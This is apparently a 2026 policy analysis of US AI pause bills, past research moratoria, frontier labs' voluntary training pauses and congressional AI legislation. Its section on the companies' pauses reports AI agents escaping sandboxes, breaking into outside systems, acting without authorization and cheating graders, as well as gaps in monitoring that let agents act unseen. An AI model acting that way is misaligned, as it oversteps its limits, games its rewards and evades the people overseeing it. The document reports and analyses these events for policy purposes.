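The approval condition is broader than any license described earlier. It applies to "artificial intelligence products" with no compute threshold, so read literally, even a new spam filter would need government approval. Although the word "license" does not appear in the bill, an enormous licensing system would be needed before anyone could resume building.

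Passing all these laws wouldn't end the halt unless one of them also contained a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium". An official couldn't end it by certifying that the conditions had been met, and it wouldn't expire on a set date.

The list also can't bind a later Congress, which could end the halt with a one-line repeal without meeting any of the conditions. The conditions show companies and voters what the sponsors want in return for lifting the halt, but S. 4214 works like a ban until Congress passes a law expressly ending it.

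That means deadlock in Congress, which helps opponents of a pause before it is enacted, helps its supporters afterward. In the Senate, 41 members could block a bill to restart construction. A president who favored the pause could also veto the bill, and just over a third of either chamber could sustain the veto. If each two-year Congress had a 20% chance of passing the necessary law, the expected wait would be ten years, with a 33% chance that the pause would last longer than that.

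The Sanders-Casar pause would end without a second law once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. But large agencies nearly always have vacancies, so if "fully staffed" were read literally, the pause might never end. A president who disliked the pause might instead hire a small staff, issue weak rules and declare the department ready. Confirming its leaders could also take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the Senate didn't confirm a director until July 2013.

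If the department took two years, the pause would last four times as long as the letter's minimum. Under the earlier break-even rule, it would then have to reduce the risk four times as much.

Stan reports that any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department once the pause ended. Roll Call adds that developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. These requirements would cover the company, its plans and the release of each model, which is more than the 2023 Hawley-Blumenthal framework clearly required.

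Khanna's plan also leads toward licensing. It would create an agency to write and enforce safety measures, and its penalties for deploying an "unauthorized" system imply that someone would have to authorize systems. The 2025 statement is an exception, since it doesn't require a regulator. But a pause bill usually ends in licensing, because its sponsors want development to resume more safely, not just later. A legislator who opposes licensing therefore has good reason to oppose most pause bills too. One who supports both should expect any delay in setting up the licensing system to lengthen the pause.

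A better design would set an end date and let a regulator extend the pause only with published evidence. For example, a six-month pause on training could allow two three-month extensions, each requiring a written finding that a specific danger remained and that the extra time would reduce it. Congress could guarantee itself a quick vote on any pause longer than a year. The Senate already has a procedure for overturning recent agency rules without 60 votes, and a pause bill could copy it. The pause could still expire while the danger remained, so the regulator should also have the power to refuse individual models.

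### Exemptions

S. 4214 has no exemptions for hospitals, universities, military sites, safety research or federal data centers. One condition for ending the halt is that officials review AI products, and they might need more computing power to do so. Exempting computers used only for evaluation would be sensible.

Casar said that his bill wouldn't pause all AI, and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. The compute threshold would in effect exempt most specialized medical models, because they usually need far fewer than 10^25 operations. Security repairs are harder to accommodate. Neither the sponsors' summary nor their press release mentions an exemption for a developer that needs to retrain a large model to fix a flaw, yet the new department is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which can require more training.

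A pause should allow training meant to remove a dangerous capability or repair a security flaw, provided the developer notifies the regulator and the result is tested. A general exemption for "safety research" would be too broad. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful, so developers could describe much of their ordinary work as safety.

### Enforcement

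Data centers are easy to find because they need land, power lines and construction crews. Under S. 4214, the energy secretary could issue subpoenas, require written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fine or prison term, so the government would probably have to ask a court to stop illegal construction. The bill also requires quarterly reports on each data center, on matters such as water, noise, wages and emissions. These reports don't have to cover the models developers train there, so they would be of little use in judging whether the halt was slowing dangerous AI.

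People who violated the Sanders-Casar bill could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk explains this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. These penalties are far more appropriate for a developer that secretly trains a large model than for one that misjudges whether its model exceeds people in "most domains". American courts can strike down criminal laws that don't give fair notice of what they prohibit, and the "most domains" definition would be an obvious target. A legally safer bill would reserve prison for people who deliberately exceed a numerical limit or defy a written order.

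Khanna would place independent auditors, who would report to the new agency, inside every frontier laboratory. This suits a pause on training or self-improvement, because outsiders can't easily see either. Auditing would work best if the auditors had access to computing logs and could report without the company's permission. His criminal penalties would also cover people who disable logging or containment systems, which would help protect the evidence auditors need.

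### Provisions for other countries

A drafter can make a domestic pause conditional on other countries pausing too, or start it without them. The findings in S. 4214 cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei as open to slowing down if other countries did too. Neither Sanders bill includes that condition. The Sanders-Casar bill would start the American pause immediately while the new department worked with the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Khanna wants a verifiable treaty with China that bans self-improving AI and provides for monitoring frontier laboratories.

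S. 4214 would also put pressure on other countries through trade. From enactment, the commerce secretary would have to block exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centers or large-scale AI work in any country without comparable laws. The ban would cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country.

To receive these exports, a country would need laws comparable to all those that Congress would have to pass before construction could resume, covering union jobs and electricity bills as well as product approval. China's approval system for public chatbots would meet only part of this requirement. Close allies would probably fail too, as would the United States itself, so the rule would at first ban these exports almost worldwide. A drafter concerned mainly with catastrophic risk could require only comparable limits on frontier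 training, which an ally could adopt without rewriting its labor laws.

The export rule has no end date and doesn't depend on the construction halt. If Congress lifted the halt but left the export rule in place, American companies could build data centers at home again but still couldn't sell the same equipment to a country without comparable laws.

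## Whether a pause would hold and what it would gain

A pause reduces danger only if developers obey it and someone uses the time well. Scientists and governments have halted risky work before, and in 2026 the leading AI companies halted some of their own. These halts provide some evidence on both points.

### Three halts in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumors, into bacteria that might escape and infect people.

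The halt was voluntary, but no laboratory is known to have broken it. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the halt with safety rules that grew stricter with the risk, while keeping the most dangerous experiments off limits. Sixteen months later, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the researchers it funded. In the meantime, researchers bred bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The experiments proved safer than many had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in late 1978.

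This halt was unusually easy to keep because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of those laboratories depended on public grants, and nobody was selling a product yet. Genentech, the first major company in the field, was founded in April 1976, when the guidelines were almost ready.

The second halt began in October 2014, when the US government stopped funding new studies that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious in mammals. It followed accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. The government also asked scientists already doing such "gain-of-function" research to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects at first, and the NIH later let several of them resume.

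Because the pause depended on what an experiment was likely to produce, scientists and officials had to argue about predictions. In 2016 NIH staff questioned whether it covered work on bat coronaviruses that EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, was supporting in Wuhan. EcoHealth argued that it didn't, and the NIH accepted this on condition that the work stop if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. A pause on AI models "likely" to be dangerous would lead to the same kind of argument.

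Government advisers finished their recommendations on gain-of-function research in May 2016, but the funding pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for the riskiest projects. The pause ran for 38 months, and the main study was already complete for the last 19. The pause didn't settle the matter, since President Trump ordered a new halt on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025.

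The European Union approved no genetically modified (GM) crops between October 1998 and May 2004, though it never voted for a halt. In June 1999 five governments, including France and Italy, announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing GM products. Companies had to comply because they couldn't legally sell an unapproved crop.

Other countries kept planting GM crops. ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology, counted about 28 million hectares worldwide in 1998 and 81 million in 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. By then the EU had written its labeling rules and approved a type of sweet corn for import. But two decades after the halt ended, European farmers were still growing only one GM crop, a corn the EU had approved before the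 halt began.

All three halts ended once there was a new procedure for approving the work. Only the 1974 halt held worldwide, but it is the least like a pause on frontier AI, since scientists gave up only a few months of research and no revenue.

### The companies' pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic then checked its records and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during outside tests. Both companies paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success.

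| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training tasks were outpacing its checks | Changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | About a month |
| OpenAI, announced in August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, but its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
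| Anthropic, announced in August | The Claude incidents | Hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, with some tasks still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic, announced in November | No incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

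According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems, and began monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models used tools. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of an alert, they are supposed to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, so some of the slowdown continues after the pause.

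OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August and that the company was still holding back some smaller experiments. About three weeks later, a research model reached the internet. Either the August work had missed the configuration error or someone had introduced it afterward.

The September pause has ended. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of what it did during the pause. OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. The agents escaped from their sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to contain them), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws they had used and tightened its network restrictions. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

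Outsiders have not confirmed all of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs.

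Anthropic told Axios that its summer pauses were meant to give it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company built a classifier that spots attempts to escape a test, blocks them and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default and to check before each test that their sandboxes worked.

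The April freeze was less dramatic but may have been more useful. Anthropic reviewed the tasks it was using for reinforcement learning and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as being broken or letting a model cheat. It fixed the flagged tasks before using them again. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms, and some flawed tasks stayed in training.

The November delay is the only one of these pauses that put off pretraining. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic had found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

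These pauses show that a company can stop part of its work, fix problems and restart. They are much weaker evidence of whether a compulsory pause would hold, because each company chose what to stop, judged its own fixes and decided when to resume. Companies can also change their promises to pause. In February Anthropic rolled back a commitment to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

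### Whether danger is growing faster than safeguards

The case for a longer, compulsory pause starts from the claim that AI is becoming dangerous faster than developers can make it safe. Anthropic's experience supports this. By spring 2026 it was creating training tasks faster than its systems could vet them. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had also failed to reveal that its models were misaligned badly enough to cause the summer's incidents.

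In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his own judgment, and nobody has tested it.

Opponents of a pause can reply that ordinary mistakes caused much of the trouble. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, an outside tester had accidentally left internet access open, which a developer can fix without halting training. Newer models may also behave better. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face attack and ran it without its usual safeguards. Its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted systems outside its task in 56% of runs, while the newer Astra never did.

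That result is encouraging, but OpenAI modeled the test on an attack it already understood, so Astra might still do something harmful in a situation nobody has thought of. Anthropic has also shown that cheating can lead to other harmful behavior. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree.

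Safeguards fairly clearly lag behind capabilities, but it is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because safety has no measure equivalent to the time horizon. The incidents are a strong reason to stop unsafe training tasks, but a weaker reason to stop every developer.

### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are different, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

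The companies' pauses partly support him, because within weeks the companies found flaws they had missed while working at full speed. But much of that work was security engineering, where flaws can be found and fixed one at a time. Reliably giving a model the right goals is much harder, and Anthropic calls it "unsettled science". Eleven productive days of repairs therefore don't show that a year of alignment research would be as productive.

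A pause on training would also deprive some researchers of new models they need to study, which matters if dangerous behavior appears only in more capable systems. For the next year or so, this would be less of a problem than it seems, because existing models already misbehave in ways nobody fully understands. Anthropic's experiment with the 80 tasks, for instance, didn't require a more capable model than the ones the company already had. The problem would grow as the pause got longer and researchers exhausted what they could learn from the old models.

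The need for AI models in security testing is a much stronger objection to banning the use of existing models than to pausing the development of new ones. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own defenses. If a law had stopped all use of those models in September, OpenAI couldn't have used them to find the holes.

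A pause also doesn't ensure that anyone works on safety. In a security drive that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. Under a legal pause, a company could instead have its researchers design the next model while it waits for the pause to end. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring a developer to show what it had fixed before it could resume training.

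### Rivals at home and in China

A company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. After OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The same article quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

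Short delays may cost companies less than they fear. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced its November measures, though the rise may have had other causes. Developers could also agree to stop together. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

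But competitors that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. *Lawfare* argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages developers from cooperating on safety, and that a joint pause is the clearest example. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the same concern inside the companies. This is a good argument for legislation, because developers that pause under a federal statute don't need an agreement with each other.

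But American law can't stop Chinese developers. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. If that is right and China kept up its usual pace, a six-month American pause would use up between half and all of the lead, while Anthropic's six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter.

That calculation probably overstates the loss. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, sometimes by distillation (training a model on another model's answers), so they might also slow down if they had fewer new American models to copy. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against theft. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier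 Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes and that the risk from China is manageable.

A pause that included China would avoid the problem, but neither the US nor the Chinese government seems eager for one. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The two countries have taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could build some trust but wouldn't let either side check what the other was training.

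During its halt on GM crops, Europe kept them out of its own fields, but farmers elsewhere nearly tripled the land they planted with them. That may be acceptable for a food safety rule, since Europe's main aim was to control what Europeans grew and ate. A regional pause on AI might offer less protection, because a dangerous model could do damage in countries that had never allowed anyone to build it.

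### Chips and methods that accumulate

If a pause stops only training, companies can keep buying chips and researchers can keep inventing better methods. When the pause ends, developers can use all the new chips and methods at once. People who worry about this call the stored-up progress an "overhang".

Suppose a developer's computing power doubles every year and training efficiency triples. Its effective computing power, which combines the two, then grows sixfold a year. If it grows by a factor of *G* during a one-year pause, the delay that remains afterward, in years, is:

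1 − ln *G* / ln 6

| During a one-year pause | *G* | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods both improve as usual | 6 | None |
| Chips improve as usual, methods at half speed | 3.5 | 3.7 months |
| Chips stop, methods improve as usual | 3 | 4.6 months |
| Chips stop, methods improve at half speed | 1.7 | 8.3 months |
| Both stop | 1 | 12 months |

The first row is too pessimistic. Developers learn a lot from each large model they train, so methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause. The first training run afterward would also take months. Still, a pause on training alone would probably delay AI by much less than the length of the pause. Halting data centers too, as Sanders's S. 4214 would do, makes the lasting delay longer.

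A pause can be useful even if AI later catches up completely, because the safety work done in the meantime remains. The more serious problem is how large a jump the first new model after the pause could be. In the first row, it could have six times the effective computing power of the last one, and nobody would have had any experience with models in between. Legislators could limit how much more computation each new model may use than the one before it, which would work like the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend.

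### Checking that developers have stopped

Large data centers are easy to find, but it is harder to tell what their chips are doing. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model repeatedly on practice tasks, which from outside the building can look much like serving customers. An inspector who counts chips or measures power use could confirm that a data center was busy without knowing whether it was training a model.

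In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues think countries could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If one method failed, another might still catch a violation. But many of the technical tools don't exist yet or haven't been tested against anyone determined to cheat, so a treaty signed today would have to rely heavily on inspectors and informants.

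The methods in that study are for sites with thousands of top-end chips, but a violator needs fewer chips as training becomes more efficient. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop superintelligence, has responded with a much stricter plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 top-end chips and banning some research into better training methods. This would make secret training much harder, but governments would have to watch universities and small companies as well as a few large laboratories.

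A pause within one country is easier to check, because officials can demand records, question employees and enter buildings. The companies are trying a voluntary version of this. Six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's at Anthropic since mid-October, according to *Punto Informatico*. Thezvi objects that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. If evaluators can't see everything even at a company that invited them in, a law would need to give them a right to the relevant records.

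For now, the US could probably enforce a pause of several months on the largest domestic training runs. It couldn't be confident that China was keeping to the same pause, and a ban on small experiments or on better methods would be very hard to enforce anywhere.

### Pacing instead of pausing

By the end of August 2026, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the speed of AI development. The campaign is called Pacing the Frontier, and Amodei adopted the phrase in his September essay. He wants companies to build AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up, but he rules out halting training or technical progress.

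His plan has three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check its training as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

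Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the essay too, but said that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public is a much weaker idea than Amodei's, because the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved models running in training or tests.

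Others objected to the call for a slowdown because it came from Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow while preparing to sell shares to the public. This conflict of interest is a reason to put the limits in a statute and have someone other than Anthropic enforce them, a position Amodei has since moved toward.

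On 30 November he set out five principles for legislation in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes them as:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators embedded in each company
- the 60-to-90-day wait before a new model helps to build its successor
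- safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing its models further

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, with an exemption for safety work. At the four-month doubling time, capabilities grow by only about 8% in 14 days, so the rule tests the procedure more than it slows development.

A statutory moratorium would stop every developer it covered, including those with good safeguards, until the law let them resume. Under Amodei's principles, developers would keep working unless they failed a test or missed a threshold. Lenient thresholds might not stop any developer, but if the thresholds were so strict that no company could meet them, the fifth principle would stop the whole frontier just as a moratorium would.

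Representative Casar answered that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason depends on China. Thezvi has asked him whether he would support an indefinite pause that every relevant country joined.

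## Taking a bill through committees: steps, time and ways it stalls

A licensing requirement, a development pause and Amodei's five principles would each have to start as a bill. Members of Congress have spent more than three years trying to pass AI bills, through committees and by shortcuts.

### Nine forums and a roadmap

After announcing his plan in June 2023, Schumer worked on it with two Republican senators, Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, and a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. They arranged three briefings for senators that summer. Between 13 September and 6 December they held nine AI Insight Forums, where more than 150 experts debated in private while senators moderated. The subjects included jobs, elections, copyright and national security, and one forum dealt with safeguards against AI's risks.

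The senators originally aimed for one comprehensive law but had dropped that plan by January 2024. Young told a Washington audience it was "fair to say" that the Senate would produce several AI bills instead, according to The Washington Times (2024). He expected the committees with jurisdiction to hold hearings and markups soon.

On 15 May 2024 the four senators, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page roadmap that contains no draft law. It mostly encourages committees to consider various subjects. Its most definite request is for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* gives that figure as a total over three years, but the roadmap's text reads "per year". The senators also asked committees to agree on shared definitions, which was sensible because each committee could otherwise define the same term differently.

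The roadmap came almost 11 months after Schumer's speech. Less than eight months of that Congress remained, and an election campaign took up much of that time.

Many outside experts disliked both the roadmap and how the senators had produced it. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected their reactions. Alondra Nelson, who had led the Biden White House's work on an AI bill of rights, objected that a year of closed-door meetings had ended without corporate accountability. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the forums "a stalling tactic" and said industry had dominated them, but IBM's chief executive praised the result. Hawley had already refused to attend a forum in September 2023, calling it a "giant cocktail party" for big technology companies.

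The claim that the forums delayed legislation is hard to prove, because Senate committees kept holding AI hearings while the forums ran, and two of them held one on the day Young announced the change of plan. The complaint that the forums were closed to the public is stronger. The senators published the experts' written statements but not the discussions, so the public cannot compare what an executive said at a forum with what he said later. Altman's reversal on licensing is easy to show only because he had asked for licensing at a public hearing.

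### What passed afterwards

On the day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections. On 31 July the Commerce Committee approved a larger batch, including the CREATE AI Act, which would have given researchers a shared national computing resource. The roadmap had endorsed that bill by name, but the full Senate never voted on it. Two years later the same resource appeared as section 423 of a House draft. One of the election bills, which would ban deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates, also stalled. Its sponsors reintroduced it in the next Congress, but in August 2026 Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it only as introduced.

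The main success was the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024. The Commerce Committee approved it in July, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent in December. The House did not act before the Congress ended, so the sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it again in February, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

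That took 11 months, even though almost nobody opposed the bill. Durbin's related bill, which would let victims sue the people who make such images, passed the Senate on 13 January 2026 but had not passed the House by August. Both bills deal with a narrow harm that is easy to explain, and neither regulates how companies develop frontier models.

### One draft, as many as eight committees

The most serious attempt at a federal frontier AI law began in the House. In 2024 Obernolte co-chaired a bipartisan task force on AI, which had 24 members from 20 committees, according to PYMNTS. It had no power to approve bills, and it ended the year with a report containing 89 recommendations. Eighteen months later, on 4 June, Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan released *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), which is 269 pages long.

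The draft covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, teacher training, workforce programs and safety rules for the largest models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if it had been a single bill.

If a bill goes to eight committees, and each independently has an 80% chance of acting in time, the chance that all eight will act is 0.8^8, or about 17%. With two committees, it is 64%. Real committees aren't independent, because a speaker who wants a bill can press all of them at once. But every extra referral gives another chair a way to stop the bill.

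Obernolte and Trahan therefore split the draft into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. Saxena first writes that 11 bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but later says this only of the bills assigned to that committee. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, and Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process."

The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors almost certainly introduced on 23 July. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) gives that date, and the bill history in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to committee the same day. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), a post dated 23 July from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, instead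 says "Tuesday", which would be 21 July.

The bill began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, who had changed it in the seven weeks since the draft. Capitol Releases quotes the policy director of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, as welcoming the bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions.

Splitting the package let the research and education bills move, since few members objected to them, but it left the most disputed part on its own. Obernolte hoped to solve this by recombining the pieces for a single floor vote in December. Members who wanted the research money would then have had a reason to accept the safety rules.

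### Waiting in Energy and Commerce

Even as a standalone bill, the FRONTIER Act went to two committees. Energy and Commerce, which writes consumer protection and communications law, took the lead, and Science also received it. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing when the House returned in November. On 16 September, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Johnson had already rejected an emergency session on AI, according to KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), and the House remained in recess until early November.

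For November, Lau and colleagues reported Trahan's rewrite of the bill but no progress in committee. The rewrite may produce a better law, but it means the text six members introduced together no longer has the support of both its authors.

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce can move fast when its members agree. It announced that it had approved 17 bills at one markup, including the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aims to stop data centers from raising other customers' electricity bills. The vote on that bill was 52 to 0. At that pace, the committee could have held a hearing on the FRONTIER Act if its chair had made it a priority.

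Many Democrats preferred to write the law after the election, when they might have more control over it. In early June, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that Senator Cantwell, asked whether Congress could pass something in 2026, answered, "It's June." Democrats won the election, so waiting helped them politically. But the bill will have to start again in January, although its sponsors can keep their text and whatever they learned from criticism of it.

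### The budget bill and state AI laws

The best-known attempt by members to avoid these delays was the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Techyes' *Ai moratorium ted cruz steve bannon trump* traces the idea to a 2024 proposal by the R Street Institute. Cruz raised it at a Senate hearing in May 2025, and Republicans on Energy and Commerce added it to their part of the budget bill that month. The House passed the bill on 22 May.

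*Senate strikes AI regulation ban from budget bill* explains that the Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority. That made the bill attractive to Republicans, who didn't need Democratic votes to pass it. But every provision in a budget bill has to affect federal spending or revenue directly. A rule about state AI laws doesn't obviously do that, so Cruz rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money. States would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws to get the money.

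The rewritten provision met the Senate's rules, but it still faced broad opposition. Public Citizen, which campaigned against it, counted 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and more than 130 advocacy groups among the opponents. Seventeen Republican governors also objected. On the weekend before the vote, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws. Techyes' *Senate drops ai moratorium budget bill* reports that Blackburn withdrew from the deal after a day of attacks from the populist right. The Senate removed the provision early on 1 July.

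The idea was less unpopular than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. After Blackburn withdrew her support, its supporters expected to lose, and Cruz himself voted to remove the provision. By September he was again promoting federal limits on state AI laws, as Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) reports. House leaders then considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, but gave up in December.

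Later versions have been much milder:

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | States could not enforce most of them for ten years |
| June 2025 | Blackburn-Cruz compromise | Five years, with exemptions for child safety and for people's names, images and likenesses |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Three years unless renewed, for laws on how companies build models |
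| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Limits on state rules about risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| November 2026 | Trahan's rewrite | Federal law displaces only weaker state laws |

The June 2026 draft would still have let states regulate how people use AI and enforce their general privacy, consumer and civil rights laws. Trahan's office said it would have affected a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content.

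In 2025 supporters of preemption asked states to give up their laws without offering federal rules in return. By 2026 they were offering audits and incident reporting. Trahan's latest version would give developers much less of what they wanted, because states could still impose stricter rules and companies would have to follow both state and federal law. That may be one reason Obernolte hasn't agreed to it. Preemption is the hardest part of the bill to trade away, because Republicans and the industry have less reason to accept federal duties without it. But Democrats and many state officials will oppose the whole bill if it preempts too much.

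### Asking for unanimous consent

The other shortcut is unanimous consent, which worked twice for the Take It Down Act. In September 2026, senators tried it twice for bills on advanced AI, and both attempts failed.

On 16 September Senator Kennedy asked for consent on his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to build a "kill switch" into advanced models. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build such a switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. He instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligence, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

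Paul's question shows the drawback of skipping markup. If the bill's definition of an advanced model was too broad, a committee could have narrowed it in an afternoon. On the Senate floor, Paul could in practice only object or let the bill through.

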